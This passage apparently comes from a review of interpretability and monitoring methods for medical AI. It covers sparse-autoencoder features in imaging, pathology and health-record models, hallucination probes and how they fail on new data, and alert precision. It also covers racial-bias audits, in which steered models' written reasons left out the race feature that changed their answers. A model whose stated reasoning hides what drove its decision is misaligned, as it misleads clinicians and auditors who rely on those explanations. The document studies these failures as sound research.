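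An SAE can have a high R² even if the activations it reconstructs contain little of medical use. The random-weight model's SAEs reached an R² of up to 0.915, but classifiers built on that model had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.65. DINOv3's R² never exceeded 0.841, yet its best SAE kept 93.0% of the full embedding's AUROC, against 90.2% for BiomedParse. DINOv3's features were also more specific to particular organs, so medical training did not make the features easier to interpret.

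Ten features are few enough for a person to review in an audit. An auditor could list their names and their weights in the classifier, and would notice if one of them stood for a type of scanner instead of an organ. But this classifier is a new one that the team built from the features. A hospital's existing classifier uses the full embedding, and may rely on information that the ten features leave out. They could easily leave out a shortcut that affects only a few patients, because it would hardly change the average AUROC.

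The tasks were also easier than diagnosis. The scans exclude pathological cases, so the results don't show whether ten features could preserve a small tumour. To test the names, the team took the 100 most specific features for each model and had MedGemma pick the right description from five. It chose correctly for 70 of BiomedParse's features and 83 of DINOv3's, compared with 20 expected from guessing. The wrong options came from randomly chosen features, so some may have described a different part of the body. No clinician took part in the test.

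In a demonstration, a language model picked features to match a request for abdominal CT images of an elderly patient. Searching with BiomedParse's features returned chest images. Searching with DINOv3's features returned abdominal images, but the paper does not settle how to search by age.

### Pathology slides and skin photographs

A pathology slide is a very large image of stained tissue, so software cuts it into tiles and computes an embedding for each. *SCALE* (2026), a study of cancer slides, trains an SAE on tile embeddings of 1,536 numbers and obtains 12,288 features, treating each as a candidate for a visible tissue pattern. Because a feature describes one tile, an auditor must also find out how the model combines thousands of tiles into a diagnosis.

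Le, Patel and colleagues (2024) had earlier applied an SAE to a pathology model, in *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders*, and compared its features with measurements that people can interpret. According to Renzulli and colleagues, the features matched specific cell types and were more robust to confounding factors. One such factor might be the laboratory that prepared the slide. *EXPOSE* (2026) uses SAEs to seek embeddings that hold up across different sources of data. It cites work by de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen on pathology models that lack robustness to differences between medical centres. Such a model might learn to recognise slides from a particular cancer centre rather than signs of the disease.

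The study that exposed shortcuts most directly is *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), which examined a classifier that separates melanoma from other skin lesions. The method reads 512 single neurons in the classifier's second-to-last layer, although Renzulli and colleagues describe it as SAE work. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues note that it could also work with SAE features.

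SemanticLens first collects the images that activate a neuron most and crops them to the relevant part. A second model, trained to place skin images and written descriptions in a shared space, converts the crops into lists of numbers. The software averages these lists and can compare the result with any written concept. The team searched for signs that dermatologists use, such as an irregular border or a blue-white veil, and for known distractions such as hair, plasters and rulers. Another method estimated how much each neuron contributed to the classifier's predictions.

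The classifier had neurons for several proper signs of melanoma, but also for red skin, blue plasters and rulers. Red skin and plasters contributed strongly to the "other" class, while rulers contributed slightly more to "melanoma". A plaster next to a melanoma could therefore make the classifier more likely to miss it.

The team pruned 40 neurons linked to the distractions and, separately, retrained the classifier on images with plasters and other artefacts pasted in at random. Both changes raised accuracy on images without artefacts, with melanoma accuracy rising from 71.4% to 72.8%. When the team added artefacts to the test images, the pruned classifier remained highly sensitive to them, and a red tint still cut its accuracy on non-melanoma images by over 20%. Retraining strongly reduced this sensitivity.

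The search found real shortcuts, but pruning the neurons it identified did not remove them. The same information probably remains in other neurons, either ones that mix several concepts or ones the search missed. The tint result also seems to conflict with the contribution scores. Those scores linked red skin to the "other" class, so a red tint should have made the classifier more likely to label a harmless lesion harmless, and an auditor relying on the scores alone would have predicted the wrong kind of error.

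### Health records as sequences of events

A health-record model takes a patient's history as input in the form of a sequence of codes, or tokens. In FlatASCEND, a small model with 14.5 million parameters, one token might stand for a troponin result in the highest fifth of values, and another for a dose of metformin. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) trained SAEs on FlatASCEND's activations at ten points, from the input to the final layer. Each activation had 384 numbers, and each SAE had 3,072 features.

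In health record models, the codes help to name the features. At the input, 45.7% of features responded to only one type of token, but by layer 6 features responded to about 30 types on average. One feature, the strongest single predictor of death, was active for high troponin (which suggests heart damage), raised white blood cells and electrolyte replacement. Another was active for benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, a combination typical of patients sedated on a ventilator.

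Only 21% of the layer-6 features recurred when the team trained the SAE three times from different random starts. The team advises treating single features as illustrations, not as robust biomarkers. An auditor who documents the troponin feature might not find it in another SAE trained on the same model.

The team also compared how well the features and the original activations predict death. Records of a whole hospital stay make this too easy, because orders for comfort care near the end reveal the outcome. The fair tests predict death from only the first 48 hours in intensive care, or death within three years from one year of outpatient records. The table gives the AUROC for each, with a simple count of tokens for comparison.

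| Data and time window | SAE features | Original activations | Token counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, whole stay | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| eICU, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| INSPECT, one year | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

The SAE features predict better than token counts only when the record already contains the answer. On the first 48 hours of data from MIMIC-IV, a collection from one US hospital, they do worse. The outpatient result is consistent with this, but it is based on only 41 deaths. The SAE keeps only 16 active features per token and seems to lose information that varies by degree, such as how ill a patient is. Its features also predicted length of stay much worse than the original activations did. An audit based on these features would therefore miss some of the model's information about a patient's risk.

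Sainsbury and colleagues then tested whether the model uses particular features. Ordinary ablation replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which adds reconstruction errors to every token. The team instead subtracted only the unwanted feature:

h' = h − f_i d_i

Here h is the original activation, f_i is the strength of the feature and d_i is its direction in the decoder. If the feature is inactive, f_i is zero and nothing changes. This cut the noise about 86-fold.

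The test case was warfarin, a drug that slows clotting and so raises a blood measure called INR. The model tends to generate higher INR results for patients on warfarin. If this effect depends on the model's features for high INR, ablating them should weaken it. Across four experiments, no result fell clearly outside the range that the team got by ablating random features. The model may still use the high-INR features, but this study doesn't establish that it does.

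### Features without a standard name

*Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026) examined how far a model's features follow the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the vocabulary for disease that hospitals share. The study applied SAEs to a transformer trained on MIMIC-IV records and used a language model to describe the features. It found that the model had learned a set of clinical concepts distinct from the ICD system, organised by how common they are.

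Some single features were candidate matches for known syndromes (groups of signs that tend to occur together). The model seems to build these features from simpler ones in earlier layers. The researchers tested the links between features with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another to see what changes downstream. They report measurable effects for pairs of linked features. They also found that some feature activations align with ICD-based disease groups held out for testing.

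A clinician might welcome a model whose concepts differ from billing categories, since two patients with the same code can be ill in different ways, but the difference makes the model's features harder for an auditor to check. Suppose a feature is active in 400 of 10,000 admissions and appears to represent sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. If 240 of those 400 admissions carry a sepsis code, and another 60 admissions have the code without the feature, the feature has a sensitivity of 80% against the code. A doctor can then review the 160 admissions that have the feature but no code. The auditor can repeat the count for men and women, or at a second hospital.

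If the feature instead represents a mixture of low sodium, a recent fall and two medication changes, there is no code to count. Someone has to write a definition and have clinicians label charts by hand. The obvious source for the definition is the patients who activate the feature, but a definition drawn from them will naturally fit them. When the feature is active in a patient who doesn't seem to meet the definition, the auditor can't easily tell whether the model has made an error, the definition is too narrow, or the feature reflects how one hospital keeps its records. The comparison with ICD groups doesn't help here, because it can confirm only features that resemble an ICD group.

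Retraining makes this worse because an unnamed feature exists only in one dictionary. If it recurs as rarely as the features in FlatASCEND did, the new dictionary may have no matching feature to test against the hand-labelled charts. With a sepsis code, the auditor can run the same count again on next year's model because the code's meaning hasn't changed.

Other data about the same patient can sometimes suggest a name for a feature. *Glyph* extracts sparse features from scans, written reports and laboratory results, and joins them into one list per sample. An auditor could check which image or report features tend to be active alongside an unnamed laboratory feature. If it usually appears with a feature for fluid around the lungs, clinicians know which charts to read first, although two features that occur together need not represent the same thing.

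## Flagging unreliable answers from internal signals

A monitor can work without named features, so researchers who test monitors on medical questions usually train a probe directly on the model's activations rather than use a feature dictionary.

### From labelled cases to an alert

Suppose a hospital wants to catch unsafe drafts among the replies that a model writes to patients. It first collects a few thousand old messages, has the model draft a reply to each, and asks clinicians to label every draft as safe or unsafe. It then runs the messages and drafts through the model, saves the activations at one layer, and trains a linear probe to predict the label:

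p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights as long as h, and w·h is the multiply-and-add step we used earlier to score jaw pain and sweating. The constant b shifts the result up or down. The logistic function σ, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b so that p is close to 1 for unsafe drafts and close to 0 for safe ones.

With h = (1.0, −0.5, 2.0), w = (0.8, −0.4, 0.5) and b = −1.0, the sum is 0.8 + 0.2 + 1.0 − 1.0 = 1.0, so p is 0.73. If the hospital sets its threshold at 0.6, the software raises an alert and holds back the draft. The hospital should choose that threshold using labelled cases that were not used to train the probe, after deciding how many false alerts its staff can handle.

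The probe adds little to the running time, since the model computes the activations anyway. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that its probes take 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds, compared with 4.3 seconds to generate the answer.

An activation has thousands of numbers, so a probe can memorise its training cases. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, trained probes to detect statements that a source document doesn't support. One probe ranked its 15,090 training responses almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9995, but reached only 0.80 on new ones. Compressing each activation to 512 numbers before training raised the AUROC on new responses to 0.89. AUROC also fell by 0.02 to 0.16 when the team accidentally ran the model at a different numerical precision from the one used in training. A hospital that lowers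 its model's precision to save memory would therefore have to test the probe again.

### Reading the prompt or the finished answer

The probe in this example reads the finished draft. A probe can also read the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so the software can send a risky message straight to a nurse. *No Answer Needed* (2025) studies such probes, which predict from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly.

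A probe applied before the model answers can learn only which questions the model tends to get wrong. Many models choose their words partly at random, so the same message might get a safe reply on one run and an unsafe reply on the next. The early probe gives both runs the same score because they start from the same activation. A probe applied to the finished answer can distinguish the two replies.

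Probes can still do well before the model answers. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) adds a few trainable vectors to the model's input, which change the activations in ways that help the probe. Mrykhin and Malykh tested three sizes of the open model Qwen3 on trivia, school mathematics and MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. In eight of the nine combinations of model size and subject, their probe did better before the answer than an ordinary probe did after it.

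By contrast, Rathmayr and colleagues found that their probes scored about 0.52, close to guessing, at the end of the prompt, and 0.73 to 0.80 when they averaged the activations over the whole answer. But they probed a different model from the one that wrote the answer, and its activations can't show what another model is about to write.

An early probe may also have learned something trivial, for instance that long questions are harder. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) checks for this by training one simple classifier on the number of words in the prompt and another on which words it contains. If these do as well as the probe, the hospital doesn't need the activations.

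### "Readable but Not Controllable"

*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test on medical questions. It examines whether a probe can detect a medical model's hallucinations and whether altering the neurons that predict them improves its answers. In this study, a hallucination is any answer marked wrong, which is broader than an invented finding in a report.

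The team used three medical models, BioMistral-7B, Meditron-7B and PMC-LLaMA-7B, and one general model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each answered about 21,000 questions from four datasets. MedMCQA and MedQA contain exam questions. The other two are the expert-labelled and automatically generated parts of PubMedQA, which contains questions about biomedical research.

The team trained a probe on the neuron activations inside the MLP of each layer and reported the best probe. The activations came from the last token of the prompt according to the paper's methods section, but from the first token of the answer according to its appendix. Results for the two positions differed by no more than about 0.02.

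| Model | Wrong answers | Probe AUROC, all datasets | AUROC from knowing only the dataset | Probe AUROC within MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 44.6% | 0.808 | 0.72 | 0.661 |
| Meditron-7B | 55.7% | 0.796 | 0.77 | 0.582 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 57.3% | 0.767 | 0.76 | 0.586 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20.8% | 0.863 | 0.67 | 0.785 |

The headline range of 0.77 to 0.86 comes from pooling the four datasets, which makes the task easier. Meditron got 74% of the MedQA questions wrong but only 5% of the automatically generated PubMedQA ones, so a classifier that recognised only the dataset could rank most wrong answers above most right ones. The fourth column gives the AUROC of such a classifier, calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong answers. For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, it is within 0.03 of the probe's AUROC, and within MedQA alone their probes are not much better than guessing.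 Llama's probe beats the dataset classifier by a wide margin and also works within each dataset, so it is much better evidence that errors can be detected from activations.

The signal is spread across many neurons. Probes on 500 randomly chosen neurons came within 0.01 of the best probes for all four models. The 50 most predictive neurons also changed almost completely from one token position to the next.

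The team then tried to use the signal to correct answers. On the 20% of questions held out for testing, they steered each model at its best layer in three ways: altering the neurons that contributed most to the layer's output, steering along the strongest overall pattern separating wrong from right answers, and steering along the difference between the average activations for wrong and right answers. As controls, they altered random neurons, steered along unrelated directions, and ran the same code with the steering strength set to zero.

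None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant benefit over the controls. Altering the selected neurons shifted the output by 0.012 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from just below zero to 0.0096. The chance of a correct answer stayed about the same when the team made the intervention stronger.

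The null result has at least two possible explanations, and the study doesn't distinguish between them. Hundreds of neurons may carry the same information, so changing some of them leaves the rest in place. Or the probe may detect that a question is hard for the model, and suppressing that signal would not supply the missing knowledge. The study also tested steering on one layer at a time and with short answers. Some of the PubMedQA comparisons had fewer than 50 wrong answers in the test set, too few to reveal a modest benefit. The null result is most reliable on the two sets of exam questions, where errors were common.

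### Transfer to new data

A hospital would run a probe on messages that differ from the probe's training data. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) tested how much of hallucination detectors' published performance remains after such a change in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. Their main benchmark was RAGTruth, in which models answer questions, summarise articles or turn structured data into prose, and human annotators mark statements that the source doesn't support.

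They first found the same pooling problem. Llama-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of the data-to-prose tasks and in about half of the other tasks. A rule that flagged every data-to-prose response and nothing else reached an AUROC of 0.71. ReDeEP, a leading detector that tracks how a model uses its source text, scored 0.73 to 0.75, and SAPLMA, an earlier probe, scored 0.70. A plain linear probe reached 0.80 on the pooled data but only 0.64 to 0.69 within single tasks.

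The team then took detectors trained on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The linear probe's score fell to 0.51, and no other method exceeded 0.56 on the full set. Neither the more complex methods nor a classifier built on SAE features consistently outperformed simple probes on either kind of data.

Most probe papers from 2026 find that detectors work poorly on subjects they weren't trained on. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) compares six subject areas, including law and finance, and reports a large drop in performance when a detector trained on one is used on another. Mrykhin and Malykh trained probes for the model Gemma 3 12B on trivia and mathematics and tested them on medical questions from MedQA, where the ordinary probe scored 0.51 and their improved one 0.53.

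Training probes on medical data doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tested changes in writing style, medical specialty and question set separately. They took 500 MedQA questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite them as textbook prose, patient language, clinical shorthand and casual chat. Probes trained on the textbook versions had a mean AUROC of 0.775 across four open models. Their AUROC fell by about 0.10 on the other styles, with the largest drop on clinical shorthand, and by only 0.03 on medical specialties left out of training. It fell by 0.12 on MMLU-medical, another set of exam questions, and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, to between 0.52 and 0.60.

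Rewriting MedMCQA questions in the style of MedQA did not help. Mishra and colleagues suspect that the cause is how each examination board writes its wrong options, but they reached this explanation by ruling out others. The probes also tended to reject correct statements that contained a negation. This would matter in a hospital, where notes often contain phrases such as "no chest pain".

Some methods transfer better to new data. *TriLens* (2026) measures how uncertain the model would be about its next word if each layer were the last, and trains a classifier on those values. Its detectors kept an AUROC above 0.79 in all 12 transfers between general-knowledge benchmarks such as SQuAD2 and TriviaQA. The table compares average AUROCs before and after a change of data.

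| Study | Change of data | Same data as training | Different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubanowska and colleagues, linear probe | RAGTruth to SQuAD | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* | Between six subject areas | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Mishra and colleagues | MedQA to MedMCQA | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Vankadaru and colleagues, mean of four models | Between four medical datasets | 0.77 | 0.59 |
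| *TriLens* | Between four benchmarks | 0.91 | 0.85 |

More varied training data may also help. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds that some probes fail badly on kinds of falsehood they were not trained on, and one scored 0.28, well below guessing. A probe trained on all the kinds did well on each of them. A hospital might therefore collect labelled drafts from several clinics and in several writing styles, though the probe may still fail on kinds of error missing from that data.

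Even a probe that ranks cases well may need a new threshold when the style of writing changes. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, the raw value of p differed from the frequency of correct statements by 0.34 on average, and the best threshold for one model ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across writing styles. A threshold chosen on tidy text could flag nearly everything or nearly nothing in ward notes.

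Nobody appears to have published a test of such a probe on clinical data from a second hospital. The medical results above come from exam questions and questions about research papers, except for 84 questions that members of the public posted online. On those 84 questions, Mishra and colleagues' probes scored 0.70 and 0.68 for the two larger models and 0.61 and 0.54 for the two smaller ones. Two hospitals can differ in abbreviations, note templates, patients and the share of unsafe drafts all at once, so a probe's performance could drop more or less between hospitals than between two exams.

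### Monitors that need no internal access

A hospital that receives only finished text from a vendor has other ways to check an answer. One is to ask the same question several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the answers by meaning and measure how evenly they are spread across the groups:

H = −Σ q_i ln q_i

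Here q_i is the share of answers in group i. If three of five answers recommend 5 mg of a drug and two recommend 50 mg, H is 0.67. If all five agree, H is 0. The method detects confabulations, which are errors that vary arbitrarily from one run to the next. If the model has learned a wrong dose and gives it every time, H is also 0 and the method misses the error. Repeated sampling also takes far longer than running a probe, and Rathmayr and colleagues cite a figure of five to ten times the computation needed for a single answer.

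Comparisons between probes and repeated sampling need care. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00 for probes and at most 0.54 for sampling. The benchmark supplied one true and one false answer to each question. The probe read the supplied answer, while the sampling methods generated new answers from the question alone, so they could not distinguish the two supplied answers. Aiersilan acknowledges that the two kinds of detector measured different things.

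Mishra and colleagues made a fairer comparison and found a smaller gap. Their probes beat a simple form of repeated sampling, with three extra answers, by 0.06 to 0.11. Asking the model whether the answer is correct, and using the probability it assigns to "yes", took less compute than sampling and performed better. This method matched the probe to within 0.01 on the two larger models, and its performance fell less when the style of writing changed. It doesn't need activations, only the probabilities of output tokens, which some vendors provide.

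Asking a model to state its confidence in words is less reliable than using its internal signals. According to *HalluCXR* (2026), five of six leading vision-language models invented abnormal findings when shown a normal chest X-ray and reported near-perfect confidence in them.

A second model can also check the first. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) inserts faults into records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. A majority vote of language-model judges caught 87% of the faults, a checker with fixed rules caught 71%, and the two together caught 97%. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. These percentages are sensitivities for inserted faults, and natural errors may be harder to spot.

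A checker can also score well by flagging too much. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tests 15 models on pairs of clinical notes that differ by one sentence, which is wrong in one note and right in the other. A model that flags every note catches all the errors but gets no pair fully right. When models had to judge both notes correctly to get credit for a pair, the results showed that they could locate the relevant passage but could not judge whether it was wrong.

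Rathmayr and colleagues apply a probe to the activations of a second model. This model is open and controlled by the hospital, and it processes the source, the question and the finished answer, so the vendor's model can stay closed. On RAGTruth, a single probe handled answers from six models, including GPT-4, with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89 depending on which open model was used. Asking the same open models directly whether the answer was supported gave an AUROC of only 0.42 to 0.73, but the team tried just one prompt, and a better one might narrow the gap.

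Pooling inflates the score here too. The best reading model scored 0.89 on all six answering models combined, but averaged 0.86 when each was scored separately. The team did not test medical text. A hospital could try this design without a vendor's cooperation, but it would first have to label several thousand of its own answers.

### How many alerts are right

Most alerts are false when hazards are rare, as in the earlier example of 20 emergencies in 1,000 messages. Suppose instead that 6% of 1,000 drafts are hazardous. A monitor with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity catches 54 of the 60 hazardous drafts and misses 6. It also flags 94 of the 940 harmless drafts, so only 54 of its 148 alerts, or 36%, are correct.

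The general formula, with s for sensitivity, c for specificity and r for the share of drafts that are hazardous, is

share of alerts that are right = s·r / (s·r + (1 − c)(1 − r))

The table applies it to the same monitor with different shares of hazardous drafts.

| Hazardous drafts per 1,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Missed | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 1 | 8% |
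| 60 | 54 | 94 | 6 | 36% |
| 360 | 324 | 64 | 36 | 84% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 50 | 90% |

The monitor is the same in every row. Researchers often include a high proportion of hazards in their test sets, because they would otherwise have to label thousands of harmless cases to find a few dangerous ones. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, for instance, tests a hallucination checker on 131 prompts with hallucinations and 129 without. If a developer reports that 90% of alerts were correct on a set like that, a clinic where 1% of drafts are hazardous might find that only 8% of its alerts are correct.

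The same effect can make the worse of two monitors look better. Vankadaru and colleagues set their probes to catch 90% of wrong answers and found that 74% of Meditron's alerts were right, compared with 41% of Llama's. They conclude that Meditron's probe performs better. But Meditron was wrong more than twice as often as Llama, so a larger share of its alerts would be right even if the two probes were equally good. The error rates and alert figures imply a specificity of about 60% for Meditron's probe and 67% for Llama's.

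F1 depends on the share of alerts that are correct, so it also falls when errors are rare. Rathmayr and colleagues' best probe had an F1 of 0.76 on the pooled data, where 35% of answers were hallucinated, but about 0.40 on answers from the two models that hallucinated in roughly 10% of cases. In *HalluScan* (2026), thresholds tuned on subjects where hallucinations were common gave an F1 of 0.06 on a subject where 2.5% of answers were hallucinated.

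AUROC doesn't depend on how common hazards are, so a clinic can't use it to work out what share of its alerts will be right. This applies even to the AUROC of 0.982 that one triage probe has reached. The clinic needs the sensitivity and specificity at the threshold it intends to use, and an estimate of how common hazards are in its own messages.

Sensitivity and specificity can also change outside a test set enriched with hazards. Researchers who collect hazards tend to find clear ones, and the harmless cases they add may be less varied than the messages in a real inbox. Testing on consecutive messages avoids both problems but requires many messages. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that when serious harm occurs in about 1% of cases, 1,000 reviewed cases contain only about ten with serious harm. A monitor that caught nine of those ten could have a true sensitivity anywhere from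 about 55% to almost 100%.

A clinic can use the enriched test set to estimate sensitivity and a run of consecutive messages to count false alerts. The false-alert count matters most when hazards are rare. If 6% of 1,000 drafts were hazardous, raising specificity from 90% to 95% would halve the false alerts from 94 to 47 and make 53% of alerts correct. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 95% would catch three more hazardous drafts but increase the share of correct alerts by only about one percentage point. These figures don't show whether clinicians would keep reading alerts that are mostly wrong.

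## Auditing for reliance on patient race

A monitor that checks answers one at a time can miss a bias that shows only across many patients. For example, a model might rate Black patients as more likely to become violent than white patients with the same history. Each rating may look reasonable by itself, so an audit has to compare the two groups to find the bias.

Ahsan and Wallace (2025) did one of the first such audits with SAE features in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* They found a race feature in each of two open Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and showed that the feature can change the model's answers. But removing it hardly reduced bias on realistic tasks.

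### Finding a race feature

The researchers used Google's published dictionaries, each with about 16,000 features, for the middle layer of each model. They ran the models on discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. The summaries came from MIMIC-III, a collection of records from a Boston hospital, and covered adults who described themselves as Black or white.

For each summary, they recorded each feature's highest activation on any token. For instance, a feature that scores 0, 7 and 2 on three tokens gets a 7 for that summary. They then trained a probe to predict the patient's race from these 16,000 numbers, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero, which leaves only a short list of features to inspect.

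In both models, the most predictive feature was one for African-American ethnicity. Used alone, it predicted race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the 2B model and 0.72 in the 9B model. Ahsan and Wallace point out that only 4.3% of the summaries state the patient's race, so the task is harder than finding explicit mentions of race.

That figure doesn't rule out the possibility that the feature only recognises words that state race. *Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 10% of the Black and white patients in MIMIC-III are Black. If the audit's sample had the same mix and doctors stated race only for Black patients, 43% of the summaries about Black patients would state it. A feature that only recognised those words would then have an AUROC of about 0.71. Running the summaries again with the words removed would show how much the feature detects beyond them.

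The feature seems to respond to other things too, judging by the passages that activate it most strongly. Some of these passages describe preterm labour or gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy), which are more common among Black patients. Others mention cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds or an altercation with the police. The researchers found a feature with a similar pattern in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

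These examples suggest that the models associate Black patients with crime and drugs, but other explanations are possible. Through attention, the activation at "cocaine" may include information from an earlier mention of the patient's race. The dictionary may also have merged concepts that often occur together, as in the earlier example of jaw pain and sweating.

In the 9B model, the next most predictive features on the probe's short list included one for family relationships and one for patients described as "interactive". An auditor who searched the feature names for racial terms would have missed both.

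### Relabelling features on clinical text

The public names of these features come from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts descriptions of SAE features based on general text. On hospital notes, the feature named for vehicle repairs was active on aortic valve replacements and tube changes.

Ahsan and Wallace therefore repeated the automated interpretation on discharge summaries. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the ten passages that activated a feature most and ten that didn't activate it, and asked for a new description. Three examples show how the new descriptions differ from the original ones.

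| Name from general text | Name from discharge summaries |
|---|---|
| Vehicle maintenance and repairs | Medical procedures or replacements, often of valves or other devices |
| Highway development and improvements | Vascular access, dialysis or blood flow |
| Items that require stock management | Administrative actions such as scheduling and discharge |

The old names may still be correct. The vehicle feature was active on general text about replacing worn-out parts, so it may represent replacement of any kind, and the highway feature responds to the word "bypass", which can mean a road or an operation. Relabelling doesn't change the feature's direction, and the new label describes only what the feature responds to in one kind of text. An auditor looking for features about dialysis needs the clinical names, because a search of the general ones would miss the relevant feature.

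The new names also need checking. Llama described one feature as the patient being Russian or speaking Russian, but the researchers read the passages and found that the feature responded to any ethnicity.

### Testing whether the feature changes answers

To find out whether the race feature affects what the models write, Ahsan and Wallace strengthened it and asked about violence. Each model read a summary of a hospital stay and had to state the patient's race, answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and explain why. The intervention raised the feature's activation:

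z_r′ = z_r + α z_max

Here z_r is the activation of the race feature, z_max is the largest activation of any feature on the same input, and α sets the strength. If z_max is 200 and α is 0.03, the race feature rises by 6. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the altered features.

The researchers ran 500 summaries with and without this change. For comparison, they did the same with a feature for white race.

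| Model | Feature | Layer | α | Change in share of "Yes" answers | Outputs stating the steered race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Black | 12 | 0.03 | +0.51 | 100% |
| 2B | White | 19 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 80% |
| 9B | Black | 20 | 0.06 | +0.80 | 78% |
| 9B | White | 31 | 0.9 | +0.09 | 100% |

Strengthening the Black feature in the 9B model added "Yes" answers for 80% of patients. This doesn't mean that the model is that biased in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the strength, α, partly for how many "Yes" answers it produced. They tried a range of strengths on 100 separate summaries and divided the share of "Yes" answers by perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text looks to another language model. For example, a strength that gives 20% "Yes" answers at a perplexity of 10 scores 0.02, and one that gives 60% at a perplexity of 12 scores 0.05.

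A rule that favours "Yes" answers will tend to select a steering strength that produces many of them. The result therefore shows that the Black feature is linked to predictions of violence, but does not measure how strong the link is.

The white feature makes the link more convincing, since the same rule for choosing α could have raised its "Yes" answers too. But the two features come from different layers, because the middle-layer candidates for a white feature also responded to phrases such as "white blood cell". The researchers instead took one from a later layer, where steering may have less effect on the answer. In the 9B model, they also used an α fifteen times larger for the white feature. The comparison is suggestive, but a fair test would use the same layer and steering strength for both features.

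An earlier study by the same group, *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025), asked the open model OLMo-7B whether 1,000 patients with anxiety were at risk of depression. When the researchers assigned a race by copying the activation for "Black" or "White" from a short sentence into the model, it answered "Yes" 8.25 percentage points more often for Black patients than for white ones. The gap was 4.3 points when they wrote the patient's race in the prompt, as in ordinary use.

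The effect of race appeared roughly twice as large with the internal intervention as with the other method. The true ratio is uncertain, because the intervention's result varied by 5.8 points across four phrasings of the question. For gender, the two methods gave almost the same gap, 3.5 and 3.6 points. An auditor who wants to know how much race matters in practice therefore also has to measure it on ordinary inputs.

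### What the written reasoning left out

In a published example from the 2B model, the answer changed from "No" to "Yes" after steering. The reasons given in the output were that the patient was stressed and anxious and was taking medication for a mental health condition. The output had already described the patient as African American, as the prompt required, but did not include race among the reasons.

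Ahsan and Wallace searched all the steered explanations for terms such as "African", "Black" and "racial" and found none. They knew the race feature had affected the answers because they had changed it themselves, but a clinician reading the explanation would have had no sign of this.

The prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning, so the explanation could only justify an answer the model had already given. Reasoning written before the answer might have mentioned race more often. A search for a few words could also miss indirect references to race.

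Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found similar omissions in hiring decisions, without steering the models. They gave seven language models pairs of job applications that differed in one respect, such as whether the name was typical of Black or white applicants. Five of the models chose applicants with Black-associated names for interview about 3 percentage points more often than applicants with white-associated names. These five models cited the racial cue in at most 30% of the responses where the decision had changed.

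In many other tests, the models' written reasoning did include race or gender as a reason, so reading it can reveal a bias. But an auditor can't treat reasoning that doesn't mention race as evidence that race played no part. An audit that tested only for disadvantage to Black applicants would have missed this bias, which ran in the other direction.

### Removing the feature

Ahsan and Wallace then tried to reduce bias by ablating the race feature, starting with a simple task. They asked the models to invent a short description of a patient with a given condition and counted how many of 500 such patients were Black. As an alternative to ablation, they told the models in the prompt to avoid stereotypes.

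| Model and condition | Share Black, no change | With feature ablated | With anti-bias prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, uterine fibroids | 99% | 73% | 84% |
| 2B, history of cocaine abuse | 88% | 46% | 64% |
| 2B, gestational hypertension | 85% | 52% | 71% |

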